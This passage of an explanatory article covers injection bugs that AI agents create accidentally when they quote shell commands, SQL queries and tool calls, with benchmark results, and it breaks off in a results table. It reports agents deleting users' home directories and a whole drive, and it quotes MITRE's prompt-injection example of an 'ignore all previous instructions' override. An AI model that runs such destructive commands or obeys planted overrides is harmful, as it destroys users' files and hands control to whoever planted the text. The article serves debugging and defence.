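# Injection Bugs That AI Agents Write Themselves When They Compose Commands and Tool Calls

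## What is an injection bug, and how can an agent write one with no attacker present?

An injection bug is a fault in which a parser interprets text meant to be data as part of the instructions in a command, database query or web page. A parser is the program that separates a string of characters into instructions and data, and shells (the programs that run typed commands), database engines and browsers all contain one. Programmers know the fault mostly as a security problem, because an attacker who can supply the data can then supply instructions too.

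AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them act, write the same bugs. An agent does much of its work by composing strings, such as a shell command that saves a file, a query that looks up a customer, or a script that renames photographs. Those strings usually contain text from somebody else. If the agent doesn't mark that text off from the command around it, an apostrophe or a backtick can change what the command does, even if nobody intended harm.

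Under the standard definitions, the input that triggers an injection bug must come from outside, but it does not have to be hostile. The American non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered catalogue of kinds of software weakness. *CWE-74*, its general entry on injection, attributes these bugs to an unchecked assumption about which text is data and which is control. Many other flaws need a further defect before they can alter what a program does, but injection problems "need only for the data to be parsed". The name is misleading because it suggests an attack, and *CWE-89*, the entry on database queries, lists "SQL injection" as "a common attack-oriented phrase".

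### A surname in a database query

In SQL, the usual language for querying databases, only punctuation separates text meant as data from the instructions around it. Crunchy Data's *Lexical Structure*, a copy of the manual for the PostgreSQL database, describes SQL input as a sequence of commands, each made up of tokens and ended by a semicolon. A token may be a key word, a name, a constant or a symbol. A text constant runs from one single quotation mark to the next. The parser has no record of where any character came from, so anyone who pastes a value between two quotation marks is relying on the value to contain none of its own.

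Suppose a user asks an agent to find the customer O'Brien. The naive query pastes the name straight in:

```sql
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'O'Brien';
```

The parser reads the query as intended up to the equals sign. The next quotation mark opens a constant, and the apostrophe in the name closes it, so the constant is the single letter O. `Brien` is now outside the quotation marks, so the parser reads it as an identifier in the query. The last quotation mark opens a second constant, which includes the semicolon and never closes. The engine rejects the query with an error.

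Escaping repairs it. To escape a character is to mark it so that the parser reads it literally, and in SQL the mark for an apostrophe is a second apostrophe. The manual for PostgreSQL gives `'Dianne''s horse'` as its example. The working query is:

```sql
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'O''Brien';
```

Parameterising avoids the question. To parameterise a query is to send the command and the data separately, so that the engine never parses the data as a command. In Python, with the built-in library for the SQLite database, it looks like this:

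```python
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = ?", ("O'Brien",))
```

The question mark is a placeholder. The engine parses the query without the surname, and the library then supplies O'Brien as the placeholder's value. The tutorial in Python's *sqlite3* documentation stores film titles such as "Monty Python's Life of Brian" this way, and they come back with their apostrophes intact.

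Deleting the apostrophe does not fix the bug. MITRE discusses this repair for the surname O'Reilly, where the query would run but the database would record the wrong name. In a lookup the effect is arguably worse. A search for OBrien finds nobody, and because the query ran without error, an agent could then report that the customer does not exist. Checking the input beforehand does not help either, because O'Brien is a valid surname that should pass, and the fault is in how the query treats it.

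### A note in a shell command

The failed query at least produced an error. Shell commands often fail without one. Suppose the user wants a file that holds this note:

```text
Run `date` to check the clock
```

Backticks around a word are a common way of showing that it is the name of a command, and technical writing is full of them. An agent might save the note like this:

```bash
echo "Run `date` to check the clock" > note.txt
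```

The double quotation marks look as though they protect the text, and they do protect most of it. In Bash, a widely used shell, they preserve every character literally except the dollar sign, the backtick, the backslash and sometimes the exclamation mark, according to the manual from GNU, the project that publishes Bash. A pair of backticks tells Bash to run whatever stands between them and put the output in its place. So the shell first runs `date`, a small program that prints the current time, then hands the completed text to `echo`, and the file ends up with something like this:

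```text
Run Sat Dec  5 09:30:00 UTC 2026 to check the clock
```

There is no sign of a problem, because the file exists and the command returns exit code zero, which conventionally means success. Other notes cause different damage. If the word in backticks is a file name such as `config.yaml`, the shell tries to run it as a command, prints an error saying that no such command exists, and writes the note without the file name. If the note mentions `git stash` in backticks, the shell runs it and sets aside the user's uncommitted work in the folder.

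*QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests shell commands written by models, uses a harder version of the same trap. In its experiments, between 23.4% and 47.0% of the failing executions still returned exit code zero.

The remedy here is quoting, which GNU's *Quoting* page defines as removing the special meaning that characters have to the shell. Single quotation marks do this completely:

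```bash
printf '%s\n' 'Run `date` to check the clock' > note.txt
```

According to the Bash Reference Manual's *Single Quotes* page, a single quotation mark cannot appear between single quotation marks, even with a backslash in front of it. Quoting a note that begins "Don't" therefore requires closing the quotation, adding an escaped apostrophe, and opening the quotation again, so the first word becomes `'Don'\''t'`. People often get this wrong. The Wooledge wiki, a guide to Bash, counts improper quoting "among the most common shell programming errors".

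Even a space can cause an injection bug. The shell uses spaces to separate arguments, so `cp Annual report.pdf backup/` makes `cp` look for two files, `Annual` and `report.pdf`, neither of which exists. The shell passes the program a list of separate arguments, called an argument vector. Software can also build that list itself and pass it directly to the program without a shell. Python's *subprocess* documentation generally recommends passing a list rather than a single string. If a string goes through the shell, the caller has to write it exactly as they would at the shell prompt, including any quoting of spaces.

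### From a request to a running program

An agent seldom types into a shell directly. The model produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, acts on that text. Many harnesses have the model make a tool call, which is a structured request, usually in JSON, that names an action and supplies its arguments. The path from the user's words to the running program can therefore include more than one parser.

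Take a user who asks an agent to record a change in Git, the version-control program, with the message "Fix `` `date` `` parsing in O'Brien's report". The model might produce this tool call:

```json
{"tool": "shell",
 "command": "git commit -m \"Fix `date` parsing in O'Brien's report\""}
```

As JSON this is flawless. The backslashes before the inner quotation marks are JSON's own escapes, and the harness removes them when it decodes the request. That leaves an ordinary command string:

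```bash
git commit -m "Fix `date` parsing in O'Brien's report"
```

The harness passes the string to a shell. The shell runs `date`, inserts the time, strips the quotation marks and starts Git with four arguments: `git`, `commit`, `-m` and a message with a timestamp in the middle. Every component has worked as specified, but the message Git stores in the project's history is not the one the agent wrote. Li and colleagues compare a structured call to an envelope. A valid call guarantees the envelope, but the correctness of the shell command still depends on the characters inside.

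Switching to single quotation marks makes this message worse in a different way:

```bash
git commit -m 'Fix `date` parsing in O'Brien's report'
```

The backticks are now safe. But the message contains two apostrophes, so the quotation marks happen to balance. The shell reads a quoted stretch up to the O, then the bare letters `Brien`, then another quoted stretch, and joins all of it into a single argument. Git records "OBriens report", with no error. A version that works keeps the double quotation marks and escapes each backtick:

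```bash
git commit -m "Fix \`date\` parsing in O'Brien's report"
```

The model also has to follow JSON's grammar, which uses the backslash as an escape character, so each of those backslashes has to appear twice inside the tool call.

A tool that accepts an argument vector needs only one:

```json
{"tool": "run",
 "args": ["git", "commit", "-m", "Fix `date` parsing in O'Brien's report"]}
```

Here the harness decodes the JSON and starts Git with the list unchanged. No shell parses the message, so its backticks and apostrophes have no special meaning.

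The developers of each harness choose which path a command takes. Li and colleagues inspected the source code of six public agent systems and found quite different choices. OpenAI's Codex passes the model's command string to a shell as an argument. SWE-agent sends it to a Bash session that stays open between commands, LangChain writes it to a shell's input, and Terminal-Bench types it into an interactive terminal. OpenHands splits the command into an argument vector and starts the program without a shell, and AutoGen saves the generated code to a temporary file before running it. The naive Git command would go wrong in any harness that passes it to a shell. Without a shell, nothing would run `date`, but the harness would still have to use the quotation marks to work out where each argument ends. Whether a model's output is correct therefore depends on which parser will read it, and the model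 may not have that information.

### Commands for now and programs for later

So far, the agent has written a command that the harness runs immediately and only once. Agents also write programs that people keep using, such as a shop's search page or a script that a colleague runs every Monday. Other people will give those programs text that the agent never saw. Researchers have studied one-off commands and lasting programs largely separately, with good reason, because a careless habit shows up differently in each.

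A one-off command has to be right for only one particular string, which the model can usually already see. Carelessness matters only if that string contains a character with a special meaning to the parser. A naive query returns the same rows as a parameterised one if the customer's name is Smith, but fails immediately if it is O'Brien. The failures therefore come from ordinary text, and a test can find them by checking the result, such as the bytes in the file, the message in the Git history or the record in the database.

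A lasting program has to be right for every string that anyone may give it. Consider a function that an agent writes for the shop:

```python
def find_customer(cur, surname):
    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"
    return cur.execute(query).fetchall()
```

It contains no apostrophe problem that a reader could point to, because it contains no surname yet. Tests with Smith, Garcia and Nguyen all pass. The function is nevertheless broken, and the first O'Brien to use the shop will see an error page. It is also unsafe, since a visitor who knows SQL can type a value that closes the quotation early and adds a condition of its own. MITRE works through a query built in just this way, which "only behaves correctly" when the value contains no single quotation mark. In that example a crafted value lifts the restriction to the user's own items and returns the whole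 table. The parameterised version is hardly any longer:

```python
def find_customer(cur, surname):
    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = ?"
    return cur.execute(query, (surname,)).fetchall()
```

Since both versions pass the same everyday tests, the fact that generated code works is little evidence that it is safe. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, a study of 32 models, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) therefore test each program for both function and security. Each task in their benchmark has two reference solutions, one that passes both tests and one that works but fails the security test. They measure the functionality-security gap, which is the difference between how often a model's code works and how often it both works and passes the security test. When a model gets one attempt at each task, the gap is the share of its programs that work but fail the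 security test.

Some commands share features of both kinds. An agent asked to copy every file in a folder may write a loop that it runs once, but the file names reach the command only as the loop runs, and the model may never have seen them. The command is as short-lived as the Git example, but it has to handle unknown text, as the shop's search function does. The Wooledge wiki's standard advice applies here, which is to put double quotation marks around every variable and write `cp -- "$src" "$dest"`, never `cp $src $dest`.

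### The contrast with prompt injection

Prompt injection has a similar name but is a different fault, in which somebody plants text that changes what a language model tries to do. MITRE files it under the same general entry because it treats a prompt as a command to the chatbot. MITRE's example is a small application that asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two entries in MITRE's catalogue. When a user submits an entry number followed by an order to ignore all previous instructions and write a poem about parrots in the style of a pirate, the chatbot writes the poem.

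In the O'Brien and backtick examples, the model is still trying to find the right customer or save the right note, but it makes a mistake when it turns that aim into a string. A shell or database engine then misinterprets the string, whereas in prompt injection a model misinterprets the text. Shells and database engines follow published grammars, so a correct string exists and anyone can check it. Prompts in ordinary language have no equivalent of single quotation marks to guarantee that a model will treat the enclosed words only as text.

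The remedies therefore differ. For the chatbot, MITRE suggests rejecting any input that does not have the exact form of an entry number. That is workable because entry numbers, unlike surnames and notes, have a fixed form. A filter that screens incoming text for planted instructions would correctly let O'Brien's name through, and the naive query would still fail on it.

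## How reliably do agents quote data in the commands they run?

Users have publicly reported quoting failures by AI agents since at least 2024. Before building QuoteBench, a test of shell commands written by models, Li and colleagues collected 86 such failures from their own sessions with coding agents, 50 involving OpenAI's Codex and 36 involving Anthropic's Claude. They also screened 412 public reports, mostly from issue trackers, read 34 in full and kept 17. A report counted only if the model had composed the faulty command and there was enough evidence to identify the mistake. Of the other 17, ten described faults in the harness and seven were out of scope.

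The survey shows which mistakes occur but not how often, because it doesn't count the commands that worked. It does show that the problem affects more than one product, since the reports that Li and colleagues cite concern Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Warp and OpenHands.

### Too little quoting, and too much

One of those reports, issue 29619 in the Claude Code tracker, is titled "Avoid shell quoting issues when passing markdown to cli tools like gh". Markdown is a plain-text notation that uses backticks for code, and `gh` is GitHub's command-line program. re-cinq's *Secure CLI Patterns*, a guide to writing safe commands, explains that text from GitHub discussions often contains backticks as formatting. If that text is placed between double quotation marks, the shell runs whatever is inside the backticks as a command and substitutes the output, as it did with the note about `date`. `gh`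 then posts the altered comment online.

In issue 48317 in the same tracker, a user complains that Claude repeatedly fails to escape text when it writes files to remote servers, where another shell may parse the command again. The user objects to the delay, since the agent needs several attempts. Each failed attempt adds another model reply and tool call. Li and colleagues note that agents commonly recover by writing a temporary script and running that, which adds steps and can leave stray files in the user's folder.

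Agents also quote things that should be left unquoted. According to the title of issue 20875 in the Codex tracker, an ambiguity in one of Codex's tools "lets models over-quote shell operators". An operator is a symbol such as the vertical bar, which sends one program's output to another. For example, `ls | wc -l` counts the files in a folder. If the bar is quoted, as in `ls '|' wc -l`, the shell treats it as ordinary text, and `ls` looks for files named `|` and `wc`.

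A report from March 2026, *Claude fails to use `rtk proxy` because of quotes* (2026), contains a complete example. The program `rtk` can run another command on the user's behalf, and a user watched Claude Code call it like this:

```bash
rtk proxy 'head -50 app/Models/Domaine.php'
```

The shell removed the quotation marks and passed `head -50 app/Models/Domaine.php` to `rtk` as a single argument. `rtk` looked for a program with that name and found none. The command works without the quotation marks. This is the reverse of an injection bug, because text meant as an instruction was treated as data. It is still the same kind of error, because the model composed a string that the next program didn't divide up as intended.

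### Deleted files

A quoting mistake can destroy a user's files, but few of the deletions that have made the news have been shown to result from one. The clearest case is issue 12637 in the Claude Code tracker, from November 2025, which Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes. Claude Code had mistakenly created a directory named `~`. When it later tried to remove that directory, it ran `rm -rf ~`, a command that deletes a directory and everything in it without asking. The shell replaces an unquoted leading tilde with the path to the user's home directory before `rm` starts, so the command applied to the home directory instead. Quoting the tilde or writing `./~` would have named the right directory.

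This is an injection bug because the tilde was data, the name of a directory, and the shell read it as an instruction to insert a path. Docker's account is second-hand, and Docker has an interest in alarming stories because it sells software for isolating agents. But the mechanism it describes is standard shell behaviour.

A better-known deletion followed in December 2025, when a user asked Claude Code to clean up an old repository and lost most of the files on a Mac. The command was `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis that the agent had "accidentally included" the home directory. Nobody has shown where the `~/` came from, as Docker acknowledges. If the model simply added an argument that did not belong there, the fault lay in its choice of what to delete, and correct quoting would not have helped.

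The cause is just as unclear in two other cases. Google's coding tool Antigravity erased a photographer's entire D: drive while trying to clear a project's cache. A report in the AI Incident Database attributes this to a "path parsing error" in an `rmdir` command, based on the agent's own review of its logs. Windows Central quotes the agent as saying that it had targeted the root of the drive instead of the project folder, but this doesn't explain why it did so. Some commenters suspected an unquoted folder name with a space in it, but neither account confirms that. In the forum post *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session*, a user of the coding tool Cursor describes losing personal documents in August 2025 but doesn't establish why the agent wrote the command.

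### How QuoteBench tests a command

Reports like these cannot give a success rate, so Li and colleagues turned the mechanisms they had found into a benchmark. QuoteBench has 56 tasks in 14 families, each built around one operation. Five families involve putting literal text somewhere, such as in a file, a JSON document, a Git commit message, an environment variable (a named value that a program inherits when it starts) or a heredoc (shell syntax for including several lines of text in a command). Another four concern file names and separate arguments, including bulk renaming and searching for files by pattern. Three use text-processing tools such as `grep` and `sed`, in whose search patterns characters that are harmless elsewhere have special meanings. The last two simulate a remote machine with its own shell.

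Each family has four tasks. One is a benign control that uses ordinary text. The other three keep the operation the same but use hazardous text, which may contain quotation marks, dollar signs, line breaks or a leading dash that many programs would interpret as the start of an option. A model that fails the control may not know how to do the operation. If it passes the control but fails the other three, the hazardous text is the more likely cause.

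The model gets one attempt. Its instructions require exactly one Bash command with no explanation, and they state that the text between two special markers is exact and literal. The test software passes the reply unchanged to `bash -c`, which runs a string as a Bash program. The command runs in a fresh folder with a 15-second time limit, inside a container with no network access.

A final-state check then decides the result. It examines only what the command left behind, which may be the bytes in a file, the arguments that a program received, the contents of a JSON document, the files in a folder or the Git history. Any command that produces the right state passes, regardless of its wording, method or exit code.

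Li and colleagues also tested the checks. For each task they generated one correct command and one naive command that just pasted the text in. The checks accepted all the correct commands. The naive ones passed on the controls but failed on the hazardous texts, so a model cannot pass a hazardous task just by pasting the text in. They also damaged the correct results in 197 ways, for example by changing a single byte, deleting a required file or leaving an extra file in the folder, and the checks rejected every damaged version. The scores below therefore probably count few wrong results as correct, although the checks could still miss a kind of damage that nobody tried.

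### One task from start to finish

The published example comes from the family in which the model writes text to a file. The model must create `out.txt` with exactly these two lines, followed by a single line break:

```text
back\slash and `date` here
'single' "double" $(pwd) 100%
```

The expression `$(pwd)` is another way of telling the shell to run a command and insert its output, and `pwd` prints the path of the current folder. A naive command puts double quotation marks around the whole text:

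```bash
echo "back\slash and `date` here
'single' "double" $(pwd) 100%" > out.txt
```

Bash starts a quoted stretch at the first double quotation mark. It leaves the backslash alone, because a backslash in front of an ordinary letter has no special meaning there. It then runs `date` and inserts the time. The line break and the apostrophes survive. The quotation mark before `double` ends the quoted stretch, the word itself stands outside the quotation marks, and the next mark starts a new stretch. Bash discards both marks. Finally it runs `pwd` and inserts the path of the folder. The file ends up like this:

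```text
back\slash and Sat Dec  5 09:30:00 UTC 2026 here
'single' double /tmp/task 100%
```

Three things are wrong with it, but there is no error message. The text happens to contain an even number of double quotation marks, so they pair up and Bash parses the text as a valid command.

Single quotation marks protect everything except the apostrophes, which need the splice that the previous section applied to "Don't":

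```bash
printf '%s\n' 'back\slash and `date` here
'\''single'\'' "double" $(pwd) 100%' > out.txt
```

The percent sign at the end of the text reveals a different shortcut, which is passing the text as `printf`'s first argument. `printf` treats that argument as a template, in which a percent sign introduces a placeholder and a backslash introduces a code such as `\n` for a line break. It will therefore misread the percent sign even if the model quotes the text perfectly for the shell. In the command above, the template is `'%s\n'`, and the text follows as a separate argument that `printf` copies literally.

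A heredoc avoids the splice altogether:

```bash
cat > out.txt <<'EOF'
back\slash and `date` here
'single' "double" $(pwd) 100%
EOF
```

The quotation marks around the first `EOF` are essential. Without them, according to re-cinq's guide, the shell substitutes variables and runs embedded commands inside the heredoc, so `date` and `pwd` would still run. The difference is only two characters, so it is easy to miss.

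### Scores when the command goes straight to Bash

Li and colleagues ran their main comparison on 31 July 2026, with eight models at their default reasoning settings. When the model's reply went directly to Bash, the models produced the right final state in 78.6% to 100% of the tasks.

| Model | Tasks passed, of 56 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56 | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 98.2% |
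| Claude Opus 5 | 54 | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 54 | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 53 | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51 | 91.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48 | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44 | 78.6% |

The eight models failed 33 of 448 tasks in total, and the two lowest-scoring models account for 20 of those failures. The other six failed 13 of 336, or about 4%. Quoting visible text for a single known shell is therefore close to a solved problem for strong models. The order among the top six means little, because each model gave only one reply per task and one task changes a model's score by 1.8 percentage points.

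Li and colleagues found similar results in a larger set of 4,368 plain commands, collected from six models with three attempts at each task and several reasoning settings. When they ran these commands on Linux, 97.3% passed, and the averages for individual models ranged from 95.4% to 99.3%. They also wrote another 42 hazardous texts and kept them unpublished so that no model could have seen them in training. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each passed 39. In an earlier private set of the same size, GPT-5.6-sol passed 41, Opus 4.8 passed 40 and Qwen3.5-27B passed 30. This suggests that neither the high scores nor Qwen3.5-27B's weaker performance depends on the particular strings in the public test.

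A correctly quoted command can still fail because the standard tools on a Mac differ slightly from the tools of the same name on Linux, and some options work on only one of the two. In an earlier round, Li and colleagues took commands that models had written in Mac sessions and ran them unchanged on Linux. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate rose from 92.9% to 100%, while Claude Fable 5's fell from 96.4% to 91.1%. A gap of a few points between two models may therefore reflect which system's tools their commands suit rather than how reliably they quote.

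### Failures with an exit code of zero

A harness normally gives the model a command's output and exit code, and an agent that sees an error can try again. But in the larger set of QuoteBench runs, between 23.4% and 47.0% of failing commands returned an exit code of zero. A test that relied on exit codes would have counted these failures as passes.

The naive `out.txt` command shows how this happens. Bash changes the text before passing it to `echo`. `echo` prints the text it receives and exits successfully, and Bash reports that exit code. No program involved has a copy of the intended text to compare with the result.

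The range is wide because Li and colleagues ran the commands in four conditions: plain commands and commands sent through the provider's own shell tool, each on a Mac and on Linux. The highest and lowest shares both came from the shell tool. With plain commands, about 35% of failures were silent on either system. The number of silent failures varied much less, from 41 to 62 in each set of 4,368 runs. The share was lowest in the condition with the most failures overall, because so many commands there failed with an error.

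On this test, roughly one command in a hundred was wrong but looked right. That rate is low for someone who runs a few commands and reads the results, but an agent may run hundreds in a working session, and nobody inspects most of the files, messages and records those commands produce. Because these errors are silent, nothing prompts the agent to retry and fix them.

### From the benchmark to everyday use

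These percentages don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary work, where the overall rate could well be lower. Li and colleagues chose the tasks because they represent known types of error, and three quarters of the tasks contain deliberately awkward text, which most everyday commands don't. An agent that works in several steps can also recover from errors it notices, whereas QuoteBench allows one attempt.

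The test is also easier than real work in other ways. The special markers show the model exactly where the data begins and ends, and the instructions say that the text is literal. A user who writes "commit this and mention that the date command is broken" gives neither hint. The model also has nothing else to do during the test. In a long session, it may quote data less carefully when it has to write a commit message while keeping track of a half-finished repair. This is a guess, since QuoteBench has no tasks of this kind.

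The test covers only Bash and closely related shells. PowerShell and the Windows command prompt have different quoting rules, so the scores don't apply to an `rmdir` command like the one that emptied the D: drive. The scores above also don't apply to commands that pass through more than one shell. On the direct path, the model can write its reply for a known parser. When Li and colleagues ran the same replies through an added shell, the success rate of every model in the main comparison fell by more than 55 percentage points.

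### BashBench and the habit of quoting variables

QuoteBench mostly covers text that the model can see. Scripts also process file names and other values that arrive later, which is why the Wooledge wiki advises quoting every variable. *BashCoder-R1* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BashBench, a benchmark that is indirectly relevant to this habit. It has 952 tasks, 773 that call for a single-line command and 179 that call for a longer script.

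Each answer goes through three tests. Bash first checks the syntax without running the code. ShellCheck, a widely used static analysis program, then reads the code for patterns known to be risky. Finally, a functional test runs the code in a temporary folder, with mock files and stand-in programs where the task needs them. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the functional tests, and the researchers reviewed all of them by hand.

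Yu and colleagues call an answer robust if it passes the syntax check and ShellCheck reports no problems. An answer usually fails if it has one unquoted variable, or one of several faults unrelated to quoting, such as continuing after an important command has failed. The robustness score therefore does not measure the rate of quoting errors, and it does not involve running code on file names that contain spaces.

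Scripts that work often fail this standard. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, wrote scripts that passed the functional test in 91.1% of tasks, but only 58.7% of its scripts got a clean report from ShellCheck. For DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning, the figures were 89.4% and 63.1%. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model, had the highest pass rate of the three, at 92.7%, but only 33.0% of its scripts were clean. Short commands were clean somewhat more often, with DeepSeek-V3.2 producing clean ones in 67.9% of tasks.

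One of DeepSeek-V3.2's scripts, which searches files and replaces text, uses the variable `$grep_opts` twice without quotation marks. ShellCheck warns about this because the shell will split the variable's value at every space. Programmers sometimes leave the quotation marks off a variable that holds several options so that the shell will split it, and ShellCheck cannot determine whether the omission was deliberate. But this script failed its functional test, and Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to the unquoted variable together with unescaped special characters in a `sed` command.

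The other script counts lines by file type and reads its input with `read`, but without the `-r` option. By default, `read` treats a backslash as an escape character and removes it, so the script would alter any name that contains one. It still passed its functional test, presumably because the test data contained no backslash that mattered. Similarly, the shop's search function in the previous section passed because the test names, Smith and Garcia, didn't contain the character that breaks it.

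Llama-3.2-1B's results also suggest that the functional tests are lenient. This very small model passed 89.9% of them on single-line tasks, although only 84.2% of its commands were valid Bash, so some commands must have passed the functional test despite failing the syntax check. No model passes the tests for 54 of the single-line tasks, so several models share the top score of 93.0%. A functional score on BashBench is weak evidence that a script handles its data correctly. The ShellCheck results are better evidence, but of a habit rather than of actual damage. They suggest that models that can quote a given text when told to preserve it still leave many variables unquoted when they get no such instruction.

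### Database queries with apostrophes

There is even less evidence for SQL. No public test appears to give an agent a value such as O'Brien, let it write a query and run it immediately, and check whether the right rows come back. Researchers have studied text-to-SQL, which means turning ordinary-language questions into queries, for years, but their error counts do not report this case separately.

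*Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (2025) provides the nearest evidence. It sorts 4,602 incorrect queries written by language models into 27 types. One type, "Missing Quote", covers queries that fail to properly enclose text, or a table or column name, in quotation marks or similar symbols, such as when a name contains a space. This confirms that models make quoting mistakes, but it does not give the failure rate for values with apostrophes, because the category also includes badly quoted names and the study started from queries that had already failed.

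The same study describes a quoting error that raises no alarm. If a query puts a column name in quotation marks and no such column exists, the SQLite database treats the name as a piece of text. Suppose an agent misspells the column `surname`:

```sql
SELECT "surnam" FROM customers;
```

SQLite can return the word "surnam" once for every customer instead of reporting an unknown column. As with the over-quoted `rtk` command, the parser treats part of the instruction as data, but this time the query succeeds.

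*UniQL* (2026), a benchmark that compares text-to-SQL across database systems, groups quoting problems with invalid syntax, unsupported functions and type-conversion errors. This broad class accounts for 56.4% of failed queries for Druid and 57.4% for Teradata, but the totals don't separate out quoting errors. Rules for quoting names and text vary between databases, so a success rate measured on SQLite may not hold for others.

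## What happens when a command passes through a second parser?

Most of the high scores on QuoteBench come from commands that a single shell reads once. Agents also run commands on remote machines, inside containers and from build scripts, where a second parser often reads them. The first parser strips the quotation marks it recognises and carries out any instructions it finds. The second parser reads what is left, which may have lost some of the quoting the model added to protect it.

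### Where the second parser comes from

The program `ssh`, which runs commands on a remote machine, joins its arguments together. According to the manual from OpenBSD, the project that develops it, `ssh` appends any extra arguments to the command, separated by spaces, before sending it to the server. The manual page for Arch Linux's *shell-quote*, a small quoting tool, shows the effect on `touch`, which creates an empty file:

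```bash
ssh host touch 'hi there'
```

The local shell removes the quotation marks and passes `hi there` to `ssh` as one argument. `ssh` then sends the string `touch hi there`, and the remote shell creates two files, `hi` and `there`. Starting `ssh` from an argument vector does not help, because `ssh` itself discards the boundaries between the arguments.

Punctuation in a quoted string can split a command in two when a second shell parses it. *Unix/Linux Shell Quoting for remote shells*, a set of teaching notes, shows that `echo "Here today ; gone tomorrow."` works locally but not through `ssh`. The remote shell treats the semicolon as the end of a command, so it prints "Here today" and reports that it cannot find a program called `gone`.

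*SSH quoting*, a blog post, explains a case with no error message:

```bash
ssh user@machine.local bash -lc "cd /tmp;pwd"
```

The user wants to move to the folder `/tmp` and print its path. The server receives `bash -lc cd /tmp;pwd` without quotation marks, so its shell parses this as two commands. The first starts another Bash, which exits without affecting the shell that started it. The second prints the path of the folder where the session began. The post describes this design as confusing but probably impossible to change, because so many programs rely on it.

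`docker exec` runs a program inside a container, and a second shell is involved only if the user adds one. According to Docker's documentation, the command must be an executable, so a chain such as `echo a && echo b` works only as `sh -c "echo a && echo b"`. The local shell parses the double-quoted text first, and the container's shell parses the result.

The first parser can be a program other than a shell. The build program `make` reads each line of a build script before a shell does, and it uses the dollar sign for its own variables. Suppose a build script contains `awk '{print $1}' sales.txt`, which should print the first column of a file. `make` replaces `$1` with nothing, because a variable named `1` normally doesn't exist, and the shell receives `awk '{print }' sales.txt`, which prints every column. The single quotation marks don't prevent this because they have no special meaning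 in `make`. According to the GNU manual, authors should double any dollar sign meant for the shell, as in `$$1`.

### One command, read twice

The note about the clock from the first section shows what a second reading does. This command is correct when one shell reads it:

```bash
printf '%s\n' 'Run `date` to check the clock' > note.txt
```

Now suppose a harness pastes it, unchanged, between the double quotation marks of another command:

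```bash
bash -c "printf '%s\n' 'Run `date` to check the clock' > note.txt"
```

The outer shell is now inside double quotation marks, where an apostrophe is an ordinary character and a backtick is not. The single quotation marks that were protecting the text have no effect on this first reading. The outer shell runs `date`, inserts the time and passes this to the inner shell:

```bash
printf '%s\n' 'Run Sat Dec  5 09:30:00 UTC 2026 to check the clock' > note.txt
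```

The inner shell faithfully protects a timestamp that should not be there.

A command can break this way even if its text contains no special characters. `echo "Hello there" > greeting.txt` is correct by itself. Inside another pair of double quotation marks it becomes:

```bash
bash -c "echo "Hello there" > greeting.txt"
```

The quotation mark before `Hello` closes the outer quotation. The outer shell therefore splits the line into two arguments, `echo Hello` and `there > greeting.txt`. The inner Bash runs only the first, so it prints "Hello", creates no file and exits with code zero.

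To repair the note command, the model can put a backslash before each backtick. Inside double quotation marks, as GNU's manual explains, Bash removes a backslash that precedes a dollar sign, backtick, double quotation mark, line break or another backslash, and leaves other backslashes alone:

```bash
bash -c "printf '%s\n' 'Run \`date\` to check the clock' > note.txt"
```

The outer shell removes the two new backslashes and keeps the one in `\n`, so the inner shell receives the original command. But the repaired text works only inside the outer quotes. If a harness runs it directly, the single quotes preserve the new backslashes, which then appear in the note.

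### Two instructions and two paths

Li and colleagues built this situation into QuoteBench to separate the model's errors from what happens to its command afterwards. They varied two things independently, using the same 56 tasks and the same checks on the final state.

One was the instruction to the model, which had two versions. The plain version states that Bash will receive the reply verbatim and run it. The other replaces that sentence with a warning that the reply will go inside double quotation marks, as `bash -c "R"`, where `R` is the reply. The warning gives no advice about quoting.

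The other was the path. On the direct path, one shell parses the reply. On the nested path, two shells parse it, because the test software pastes the reply into `bash -c "R"` without escaping anything.

Each model wrote one reply to each task under each instruction, and the software ran every stored reply along both paths. This gives four cells. For GPT-5.6-sol they are:

| Instruction | Direct path | Nested path |
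|---|---|---|
| Plain | 94.6% (53 tasks) | 30.4% (17 tasks) |
| With the warning | 55.4% (31 tasks) | 91.1% (51 tasks) |

The replies within a row are identical, so any difference in results comes from the path alone. Li and colleagues call the change along the top row "damage". They call the change down the right-hand column "compensation" because it shows how much the model regains by writing a different command when it knows about the outer quotation marks.

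An ordinary evaluation would see only two of the cells, the ones in which the instruction matches the path. The difference between them is the matched gap, and it always equals damage plus compensation, because the score in the top right cell cancels out. In tasks, and then in percentage points:

```text
matched gap  =  damage     +  compensation
51 - 53      =  (17 - 53)  +  (51 - 17)
-2           =  -36        +  34
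-3.6         =  -64.3      +  60.7
```

The second parser broke 36 of GPT-5.6-sol's 53 working commands. When the model knew about the parser, it wrote different commands that made up for almost all of the loss, so its scores with and without the parser differed by only 3.6 points. If a harness added such a parser without telling the model, the relevant score would be 30.4%.

### The results for eight models

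All eight models in the main comparison scored far below their direct-path scores from the previous section, but they differed greatly in how much they recovered.

| Model | Plain, nested | Damage | Warning, nested | Compensation | Matched gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 30.4% | -64.3 | 91.1% | +60.7 | -3.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.6% | -71.4 | 89.3% | +60.7 | -10.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.4% | -66.1 | 89.3% | +58.9 | -7.1 |
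| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | -73.2 | 80.4% | +55.4 | -17.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.6% | -67.9 | 58.9% | +30.4 | -37.5 |
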